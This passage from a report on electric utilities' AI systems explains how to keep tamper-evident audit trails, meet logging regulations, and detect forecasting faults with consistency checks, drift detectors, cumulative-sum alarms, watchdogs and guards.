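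The parts around the model also change over time. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed each one and when. In one of their invented scenarios, a hospital's assistant drafts visit notes, and patients' follow-up care starts to slip. To find out whether the assistant contributed, investigators need to know its version, its settings and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any edits. A grid operator could calculate the same rate for outage reviews, where a rate near 100 percent could mean that reviewers no longer read the suggestions.

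Each agent needs its own account. If an agent logs in with an operator's account, the agent's actions will be recorded as the operator's. Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl*, reports that three-quarters of organizations say they don't fully oversee the accounts that agents and other AI tools use. The figure covers organizations in general, and utilities may differ.

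### Storage is cheap

A forecaster that reads 5,000 inputs of 8 bytes each takes in 40,000 bytes at a time. If it runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, that makes 11.5 MB a day, or 4.2 gigabytes (GB) a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a year's worth of inputs costs about a dollar a year to keep. Other records take more space:

| What the utility keeps | Size per year |
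|---|---|
| 5,000 inputs every five minutes | 4.2 GB |
| The same, with a time and a quality flag for each value | 8.9 GB |
| A fresh copy of a 100 MB model every night | 37 GB |
| 1,000 agent answers a day, each with 100,000 bytes of prompts, documents and tool results | 37 GB |
| Hourly readings from a million household meters | 70 GB |
| 5,000 inputs 30 times a second | 38,000 GB |

Even the last row would cost only about $9,000 a year at that price, and few AI systems read data so fast.

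Most of the cost is people's time. Someone has to match the forecast in one database with the operator's override in a second and the substation measurements in a third, and each database may identify the same transformer differently. Utility Dive has published a complaint that utilities consistently underinvest in data governance and often keep separate databases. EPRI also found gaps in what utilities know about managing data for security analytics. It calls data lineage, which is close to what this report calls provenance, an important prerequisite for trustworthy AI.

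Saved models also need upkeep, because a model from three years ago may need software library versions that no current computer at the utility has. Engineers can save the whole software environment along with the model, but they have to test periodically that it still starts. If a model runs on the vendor's computers, the utility can't do this itself and has to negotiate for it with the vendor.

### Designs for an audit trail

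The nine fields describe one decision. Ojewale and colleagues propose placing such entries in an audit trail, a longer chronological record that links technical events, such as training runs and updates, with the approvals behind them. They argue that the usual documents leave gaps. A model card, the standard summary of what a model can do and how its makers tested it, describes a single moment. Engineers' tracking tools record settings and scores in detail but often omit who approved a change and on what conditions.

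For B, the approvals might be the most useful part of the record. Suppose one team approved the retrained model after testing it with the old filter, and another approved the new filter after testing it with the old model. Both tests would have gone well, with mean errors of 50 and 60 MW in the evening hours. The audit trail would show both approvals but no test of the retrained model with the new filter. Repairing the filter would not fix that gap in the approval process.

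In this design, small pieces of code in the existing software send an entry to a store whenever something relevant happens. The store accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, and reviewers search it through a separate interface. Ojewale and colleagues have published a software library that adds this to common language-model workflows, so the design is practical to build, though a utility would still have to connect its own control-room systems.

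People have reasons to alter records after a blackout, so the store should make any alteration visible. A common method is the hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the data changes the fingerprint completely. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, its fingerprint is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Each fingerprint thus depends on the previous one, and through it on every earlier record. If someone changes Tuesday's forecast on Friday, the fingerprints from Tuesday onward will no longer match. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate them, so the utility should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party every day. The chain protects only against later changes, so it can't show whether a sensor reading was wrong when it was recorded.

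Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply similar ideas to AI agents that defend computer networks. Their log includes the actions the agent considered as well as the one it took. They want to keep the log where the agent can't rewrite it, and for high-impact systems they recommend a one-way channel, which carries records out but lets nothing back in. They also define evidence completeness as the share of required items available when an incident occurs, and suggest 95 percent as a passing mark.

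That measure counts all items equally, though some matter more than others. A utility that has 19 of 20 required items passes at exactly 95 percent, but if the missing item is the model version, nobody can replay the decision. A better rule would require every item needed for a replay and apply the percentage to the rest.

A complete log can also show that the agent lacked information it needed. In one invented case from Kang and colleagues, staff rename many files on an important server during an approved data migration, and an agent treats this as an attack and cuts the server off. The case passes their evidence check, and the review finds that nobody had given the agent the maintenance schedule. A forecasting model has the same problem if its inputs omit a factory's planned shutdown.

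### What disturbance recorders already capture

The grid side of the record is in much better shape, because electrical disturbances have had their own recorders for decades. The Task Force that investigated the 2003 blackout had to work through thousands of data items to establish the order of events, and it recommended requiring recorders with synchronized clocks. NERC's standard PRC-002 now requires owners of selected substations, lines and large power plants to keep three kinds of data:

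| Data | What it captures | Minimum detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | When each circuit breaker opened or closed | Time of each change |
| Fault recording | Voltage and current during a short circuit | 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second |
| Dynamic disturbance recording | Slower swings in voltage, frequency and power flow | 30 values a second |

Clocks must be within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Owners must be able to retrieve the data for 10 days and must normally supply them within 30 days of a request. A newer standard, PRC-028, extends recording to solar, wind and battery plants that connect through inverters, and includes the inverters' fault codes.

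The voltage dips that led Virginia's data centers to disconnect in July 2024 lasted no more than 66 milliseconds. A SCADA system that polls every few seconds could miss them altogether, while a fault recorder at 960 samples a second takes up to about 63 samples of each. Synchronized time matters as much as the sampling rate, because without it investigators can be unsure of the order of events, as they were with the two waves of disconnections in July 2026.

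The recorders provide very good evidence for the fifth question but none for the first three, since breaker and voltage traces don't show what data went into a forecasting model. For the fourth, they show when a breaker opened but not which person or program opened it. An AI record can copy their best features, such as fixed minimum contents, a common clock and a duty to hand over the data. Timestamps accurate to one second are enough for a forecast made four hours ahead, but software that controls batteries within a second needs clocks nearly as accurate as a fault recorder's.

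Ten days would be far too short for AI records, however. A short circuit is obvious at once, but a fault in a data feed can go unnoticed for more than six months, as one did at ERCOT. A utility that deleted its records after six months would lose the start of such a problem, including whatever change caused it. Keeping records for at least two years would also let investigators compare a bad winter evening with one from the previous winter.

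### What utilities can reconstruct today

In October 2026, Wilden quoted an expert who thought that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what inputs an AI system had received, what it had done and why. Swidey takes the same view of AI security tools. These are two people's judgments, and Swidey's company stands to gain from the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how many utilities could produce a complete record. Leest and colleagues' focus groups in other industries make the claim plausible, since most of the participating teams traced faults by hand and from memory.

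New York may soon provide better evidence. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, gives September 17 as the start of the state's audit of gas, water and electric utilities. According to Utility Dive, the Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which it will compare with accepted governance frameworks, partly because the true extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear." The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, and must report twice a year, starting within 60 days. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

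An inventory falls well short of traceability. An investigator could learn from it that B exists, what kind of model it is and perhaps who is responsible for it, but not what B read at 2:55 p.m. on January 13. Neither account of the order mentions a duty to log individual decisions. Still, an inventory is a sensible first step, because a utility can't keep records for a system it has forgotten it uses.

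Self-reported inventories can also omit systems. Zou (2026) writes in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that when the state's agencies had to report AI that could "directly impact the public," only 13 of roughly 100 did so publicly, and critics worried that the guidelines were too ambiguous. The commission's definition for utilities is broader, covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That clearly includes B, but it might also include dispatch software with no learned model, so utilities may disagree about what to list.

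### The European Union's logging duties

The EU's AI Act goes further, on paper. Article 12, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Providers, the companies that develop or sell the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers, here the utilities.

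These duties don't apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for providers and deployers of standalone systems. The date for AI embedded in certain regulated products is August 2, 2028.

The Act also doesn't specify which data to log, as appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out. Article 12 lists minimum fields, such as the database that the system searched and the people who verified a match, but only for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. BAUER GROUP's draft presents these fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. A utility that followed the draft would record when B ran and who supervised it, but not the model version.

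The amendment that postponed the duties may also exempt many utility systems. The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes a safety function as one whose intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant only for purposes such as performance optimization, efficiency or automation. A vendor could describe a load forecaster as a tool for scheduling power plants cheaply, even though a forecast error can leave a neighborhood without heat. Until regulators and courts decide how to treat such cases, a utility that wants traceable forecasts should write that requirement into its contracts.

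### Secrecy, security and privacy

Most of the record contains no vendor trade secrets, because the inputs, outputs, commands and results belong to the utility's own operations. If a vendor objects to sharing the model itself, the vendor or a neutral third party can keep it, while the utility stores only a fingerprint of the model file. After a failure, the vendor produces the file, and if its fingerprint matches, investigators know it is the model that ran. The vendor can then run the replays under supervision. This also protects an honest vendor, since the utility can't blame the model for a fault in the utility's own filter.

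The method works less well for a language model that the vendor hosts, because the utility never has the file to fingerprint. The utility can only ask the vendor to promise to keep each version available for a set period after retiring it. Small utilities would do better to negotiate such terms as a group or have a regulator require them.

Grid security is a more serious concern. A full set of decision records would show an attacker which lines run close to their limits and which sensors the forecasts depend on. A one-way channel prevents attackers from using the archive to reach the control system, but it doesn't protect the archive itself. The utility can encrypt the records and give investigators access only to the hours around an incident. Some risk remains, so a utility could reasonably log less for a minor tool than for one that sends commands to equipment.

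Household meter readings reveal when people are at home, so customers benefit if the utility doesn't keep them long. The utility can often keep less data without losing much. On Maple Street, the average before the filter, the average after it and the number of discarded readings would have been enough to raise suspicion. But to replay the filter in full, the utility would need the ten individual readings. As a compromise, it can keep individual readings for a few months, under codes instead of names, and the street totals for longer.

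A utility can delete readings and still keep a store that doesn't allow changes if it holds the readings in a separate file and puts only the file's fingerprint in the chain. After the utility deletes the file, the chain can still be verified, and the fingerprint shows that a file existed without revealing its contents.

### Records that people can search

A forecaster that runs every five minutes produces 105,120 records a year, which are no help if finding the right one takes two weeks. The simplest remedy is to give each forecast an identification number and include it in every later entry about that forecast, including the operator's override, the dispatch schedule and the measured result. An engineer can then find the forecast's whole history with a single search. Engineers should also be able to search by version and size of error, for example to list every forecast from model version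 15 that was more than 100 MW too low. For B, almost all of those forecasts would have been for evening hours.

Swidey suggests asking vendors, before signing a contract, whether they can produce a complete audit trail for any decision from the past three years. A utility can test its own records by choosing 20 past decisions at random and having someone who wasn't involved answer the five questions for each. If a tenth of all records were unusable, a sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. The utility would also learn how long a reconstruction takes, which it should know before an outage.

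## What to monitor so that a failure is noticed

Investigators can use good records to reconstruct B's forecasts, but only after someone has noticed a problem. B's own indicators stayed green, so at least one monitor must measure service using data that doesn't pass through the AI system.

If the utility scores B's forecasts against household meter readings from the same filtered database that B uses, the new filter will have removed the car chargers from those readings too. The "actual" load will then be too low, and B's forecasts will look better than they are. Substation meters, frequency recorders and the list of disconnected customers don't depend on the filter. The program that reads them should also run on its own server, so that it keeps working if B's server fails.

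Machine-learning teams often don't monitor real-world outcomes. Of the seven focus groups Leest and colleagues held, six tracked their models' predictions but only four tracked outcomes, partly because a change in business results is hard to link to one model. A utility can measure outcomes more easily because it already meters the load it serves. But low grid frequency doesn't show which system is at fault either, so the utility also needs monitors closer to the AI.

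### Checks on data and software

In an end-to-end test, engineers send a known input through the whole system and check the output. For B, they could store the raw inputs from ten past evenings and run them through the filter and the model every night. After the update, forecasts for evenings with heavy car charging would have come out about 200 MW too low. But the test covers only the conditions in its stored cases, and engineers have to keep its results out of the dispatch software.

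A stale-data check detects inputs that have stopped updating. Timestamps alone aren't enough, because a gateway can put a new time on an old value, so the check should also flag values that stay the same for too long. The time limit depends on the input. A temperature that doesn't change by a tenth of a degree in six hours is suspicious, but a switch can stay closed for months. Stale data can also affect other data. One team in the focus groups found that a table had not refreshed, which left a second table built on it incomplete. The check misses data that are fresh but wrong, including B's.

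A physical consistency check compares measurements that are related by the laws of physics. On Maple Street, the transformer would have shown about 48 kW at 7 p.m., while the filtered average implied only 20 kW for the ten homes. A program that compared the two totals would have exposed the filter immediately, provided it used the data that reached the model and not the raw readings. Like the state estimator, this check can miss errors that cancel out.

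### Checks on the forecast and its use

The utility can also compare B with a simple baseline forecast, such as last week's load adjusted for temperature. Unlike an error score, this comparison doesn't require the actual load. If the baseline predicts 4,000 MW for the evening and B predicts 3,800 MW, operators can see the difference in the afternoon and still have time to start a plant.

A simple forecast is often wrong, so comparing the model with it can cause false alarms. Suppose the simple forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW and a healthy model's errors have one of 60 MW. If the errors are independent, the gap between the forecasts has a standard deviation of √(100² + 60²) = 117 MW. An alarm for every hour in which the model is at least 150 MW below the simple forecast would then go off falsely more than twice a day. Using the average gap over four evening hours instead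 reduces false alarms to about two a year, though the real number would be higher because errors in neighboring hours tend to be similar. The comparison also misses any error that both forecasts share.

Comparing the reserve used with the reserve planned shows how close the grid is to a shortage. In an ordinary hour, B's errors use at most 20 MW of the 150 MW reserve, while in the evening they use all of it. An alarm set at 100 MW would sound during the first bad hour, but it would not sound if B forecast too high. It would also sound when a power plant trips, so the utility should subtract reserve used for reasons other than B's errors.

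Operators' overrides are another clue. If operators start adding 200 MW to the forecast every evening, they have probably found a fault, even if nobody has reported it. A drop in overrides is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or people may have stopped checking it.

### Drift detectors

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data imply, that makes a trained model less fit for use. Most drift detectors compare recent inputs with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the values into ranges and calculates

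PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of recent values in range *i* and *q*ᵢ the share in the training data. Suppose 4 percent of the evening household readings in B's training data were above 8 kW. The filter reduces that to zero, which the detector counts as 0.1 percent to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With just two ranges, above and below 8 kW, the index is 0.145. A common rule of thumb treats 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one, so B's fault would rank as moderate.

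Temperatures in July and January, by contrast, barely overlap. A detector that compared the two months would report a very large change, although a good load model handles both seasons. The index measures how much the inputs have changed, which is a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Leest and colleagues likewise argue that a team cannot tell from the source or size of drift whether to intervene.

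A detector that monitors only inputs also misses changes in how those inputs relate to demand. If customers replace gas furnaces with electric heat pumps, a 20°F evening produces the same input readings as it did five years ago, but demand is higher. Only comparing forecasts with actual load can reveal the change. Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or recalibrating a load model when electrification starts to bias its forecasts.

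The monitors would have detected B's fault at very different times:

| Monitor | First warning |
|---|---|
| End-to-end test | Overnight, right after the update |
| Physical consistency check | 2:55 p.m., when B's inputs close |
| Comparison with a simple forecast | 3:00 p.m., when B issues its forecast |
| Reserve use | During the first bad hour |
| Cumulative-sum alarm (explained below) | End of the second bad hour |
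| Drift detector | Probably after a day or more of new data |
| Operator overrides | Days later, if operators start correcting B |
| Stale-data check | Never |

### A cumulative-sum alarm on forecaster B

Many forecasts are a little too low for an hour, and a utility doesn't want an alarm each time. It wants one when the errors keep going in the same direction. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm does this by adding up under-forecasts from hour to hour:

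*S* = max(0, previous *S* + actual load − forecast − 30)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches 300 MW. Subtracting 30 MW each hour keeps small errors from accumulating, and not letting *S* fall below zero prevents a long run of over-forecasts from hiding a later problem.

In B's ordinary hours, the forecast is 20 MW too high or too low, so *S* stays at zero. In the first bad hour, the forecast is 200 MW too low and *S* rises to 170. In the second, *S* reaches 340 and the alarm sounds, with two bad hours still to come. An alarm set at a daily percentage error of 2 percent would never sound, because B's error averages 1.25 percent every day.

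During a shortage, the figure for actual load has to include an estimate of what disconnected customers would have used, as it did in the investigation of B. With metered load alone, a forecast 1,000 MW too low would appear to be only 150 MW too low, the size of the reserve. For B, using metered load would delay the alarm by an hour, because *S* would go from 120 to 240 to 360.

Short, moderate errors can also go undetected. If B were 60 MW too low in each of the four hours, *S* would reach only 120 MW and fall back to zero overnight. The utility can catch such errors by keeping a separate sum for each hour of the day. The sum for 7 p.m. would then grow by 30 MW a day and trigger the alarm on the tenth day.

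### How often the alarm is wrong

A healthy forecaster might have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 60 MW. Its mean absolute error would be 48 MW, almost the same as B's 50. *S* would usually stay low, because it loses 30 MW an hour on average, but it would occasionally reach 300 by chance.

Measured in standard deviations, the allowance is *k* = 30/60 = 0.5 and the threshold is *h* = 300/60 = 5. A standard approximation for the average time between false alarms is

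[exp(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1] / (2*k*²), with *b* = *h* + 1.166

The 1.166 corrects for the fact that *S* moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Here *b* is 6.166, so the result is (476.3 − 6.2 − 1) / 0.5 = 938 hours. Published tables give a more exact value of 931 hours, or about 39 days. They also show the effect of changing the threshold:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Alarm for B after |
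|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 14 days | 2 hours |
| 300 MW | 39 days | 2 hours |
| 360 MW | 106 days | 3 hours |

The sum described so far catches only under-forecasts. Adding a second sum to catch over-forecasts would halve the time between false alarms, to about 19 days.

The allowance matters as much as the threshold. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the rule is to set the allowance at half the shift the alarm should detect. An allowance of 30 MW is therefore best for a lasting error of 60 MW, which the alarm catches after about 10 hours on average. For errors the size of B's, an allowance of 90 MW and a threshold of 100 MW would work better, because *S* would reach 110 in the first bad hour and false alarms would be about as rare as before. But a lasting error of 60 MW would take about 26 hours to detect. A utility can run both versions if it accepts more false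 alarms.

Mathematicians have proved that this type of alarm has the shortest worst-case delay when observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known, according to *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017). Polunchenko and Raghavan also warn that alarms designed for independent data can be seriously misleading when the data are correlated.

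### Correlated errors

Hourly forecast errors are rarely independent. If a cold front arrives three hours early, the forecast will probably be too low for all three hours. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) that successive measurements become correlated when the time between them is shorter than the time the system takes to absorb a disturbance.

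Correlation produces longer runs of errors in the same direction, which are exactly what the alarm looks for. If each error has a correlation of *φ* with the previous one, and the correlation fades by the same factor each hour, a long sum of errors varies as much as if they were independent with a standard deviation of

*σ* √[(1 + *φ*) / (1 − *φ*)]

With *σ* = 60 MW and *φ* = 0.5, this standard deviation is 104 MW, so the 300 MW threshold is about three standard deviations instead of five. I roughly calculate that false alarms would come every few days instead of every 39 days.

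*Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* (Tyagi and Yadav, 2021) shows a similar drop in a simulation of a related alarm that smooths the data before adding them up. Without correlation, the alarm ran for an average of 631 observations before going off falsely. The average fell to 161 when 40 percent of the underlying level's deviation carried over from one observation to the next, and to 72 when 80 percent did. *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes* (Prajapati, 2013) reviews earlier research which found that correlation can also delay the detection of large shifts.

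One remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and monitor only the unexpected part. If *φ* is 0.5 and the forecast suddenly becomes 200 MW too low, the unexpected part is 200 MW in the first hour but only 100 MW in each later hour, because the method now predicts half of the error. Larsen and colleagues point out this weakness and add that the resulting chart is harder to interpret. An easier remedy is to monitor the original errors and raise the alarm threshold. The utility can run the alarm on a year of past errors from when the forecaster worked well, count the false alarms, and adjust the threshold until the number is acceptable.

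### Trial running

A utility can find some faults before anyone depends on the system. Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new AI system alongside human decision-makers for some months without acting on its output. After that, people approve each recommendation, and the system acts by itself only in specific functions where it has met clear criteria, such as 99 percent of its recommendations having proved correct.

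A week-long trial would have exposed B, which failed every evening after the update. But a forecaster that failed for four hours on each of the 15 coldest evenings of the year would be wrong for only 60 of 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent, and would pass the 99 percent test. A trial from April to September would include none of those evenings. The criteria should therefore cover the hours that matter most, and the utility can add stored data from past winters to the trial.

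Trial running, like replay, can't reveal a failure of interaction such as the one on the invented island, because the software's decisions don't affect the grid. To find this problem, the utility has to simulate the batteries together or connect them in small groups.

### Watchdogs and guards

Some utilities have a watchdog that checks the AI system's input data and processing time, according to Stewart and colleagues. B would have passed these checks, because its data arrived on time with good quality flags and its calculations took no longer than usual. A watchdog would have caught the fault only if it also monitored reserve use or forecast errors.

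The watchdog can also fail, and a lack of alarms doesn't show whether it is still working. Engineers can solve this by having the watchdog send a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. FirstEnergy had no such safeguard when its alarm program stalled in 2003.

A guard goes further than a watchdog by blocking or changing an output. Examples are the simple device that keeps a complex industrial controller within safe limits and the limit of 10 MW a minute on the island's batteries. Stewart and colleagues similarly suggest a rule-based program to catch any recommendation that would overload a line.

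They add that utilities can relax such checks as trust in the AI grows. That seems unwise for a check that costs little to run. Staff are likely to look less closely after years without trouble, which makes the check more important.

### Whether to assure the model or the guard

Engineers disagree about where to put most of the effort. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two approaches. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers try to justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. In the "dependability" approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby favor, engineers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can verify by conventional methods.

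Bloomfield and Rushby mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence when failures have to be very rare. Engineers of conventional critical systems make up for this by understanding in detail how the system works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning. A simple calculation supports their claim about testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a forecaster fails no more than once in a million forecasts, a utility would need about three million independent forecasts without a failure, which would take about 342 years at one forecast an hour.

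But a guard also needs information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles, which requires AI. They therefore accept that both approaches are needed and propose layers in which simpler or different systems guard any guard that uses AI.

How much a utility can rely on a guard depends on the task. Engineers can write a good guard for battery commands because they can measure the battery's charge and the flow on the line. They can't measure tomorrow's load, so a guard for a load forecast has to compare it with another forecast. Suppose the guard allows any forecast within 5 percent of a simple baseline of 4,000 MW. B's forecast of 3,800 MW would just pass. A 3 percent limit would stop it, but would also reject a good model's forecasts on unusual days, when the model's advantage over the baseline is greatest.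 For forecasts, a utility therefore needs to put more work into the model and its testing, and hold enough reserve for the errors that remain.

Any monitor can miss the same failures as the system it checks. If engineers train a second model on the same filtered readings, the two models will probably agree, and their agreement will be weak evidence that either is right. Using different data matters more than using a different algorithm. For example, the transformer meter on Maple Street is more useful for checking B than a second neural network with B's inputs.

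### Too many alarms and too much trust

One objection to adding all these monitors is that operators already have too much to watch. A working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the challenges of running a grid. Stewart and colleagues list alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alerts are false, among the risks of AI tools.

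The objection is serious. If a utility has 50 monitors and each gives a false alarm every 39 days, staff will get about 470 false alarms a year. If there are also two real faults a year, an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 99.6 percent of the time.

One team in the focus groups reduced the problem by treating a change as important only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values and the model's predictions. If two independent alarms each give a false alarm on one day in 39, both do so on the same day only about once in four years. In practice, alarms are less independent, since an early cold front could set off several. A combined alarm also misses faults that affect only one signal. A utility could therefore send single alarms to the data team to review the next morning, and interrupt the control room only when several go off together or when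 reserve is running out.

Operators may trust the software when it reports normal operation and stop checking its outputs, which would remove a useful source of warnings. One focus group participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," because colleagues reported unexpected outputs.

A display could replace the green light with the last few forecast errors, the reserve remaining and the time of the last successful end-to-end test. An operator who sees "150 of 150 MW used" knows that the reserve is used up, which "system healthy" would not show. Utilities can also hold drills in which operators run the grid without the AI system. Stewart and colleagues want staff to keep learning the basics of power-system operation alongside the new tools. Staff will need those basics if the AI has to be switched off.

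### The risk of switching AI off

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory argue that withdrawing an AI system at the first sign of trouble, or never installing one, also carries risk: "inaction is not a neutral or risk-free decision." People working by hand can be slow, misread a complicated situation or fall behind in an emergency. The researchers expect these problems to get worse as grids become more complex.

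They rate the consequences of failures in AI systems and of doing without AI, using the same criteria, such as the size of an outage and the danger to people:

| Use | If the AI goes wrong | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Automatic control of the grid | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Stewart and colleagues caution that the severity of an AI failure depends on how a utility uses the system. Still, they support different responses to an alarm. A utility should quickly withdraw an automatic controller that behaves strangely, because a malfunction could do more harm than operating without it. If a fault-location tool's answers look doubtful, it may be better to keep using the tool and have staff check them.

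The same reasoning applies to the threshold for B's cumulative-sum alarm. Suppose the utility uses a cruder forecast for a day after every alarm, which costs an extra $20,000. If errors are independent, a threshold of 300 MW gives about 9.4 false alarms a year, and 360 MW gives about 3.4. The higher threshold saves about $120,000 a year, but it detects a fault like B's an hour later. At the prices used earlier, that hour costs $259,000, assuming that operators could have prevented the shortage once they had the alarm. The lower threshold is worthwhile if such faults occur more than about once every two years.

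The utility could respond to alarms more cheaply by keeping B running and holding 50 MW more reserve while an engineer investigates, instead of withdrawing B. If that costs $2,000 per false alarm, the lower threshold then pays for itself even if a fault like B's occurs only once in 20 years.
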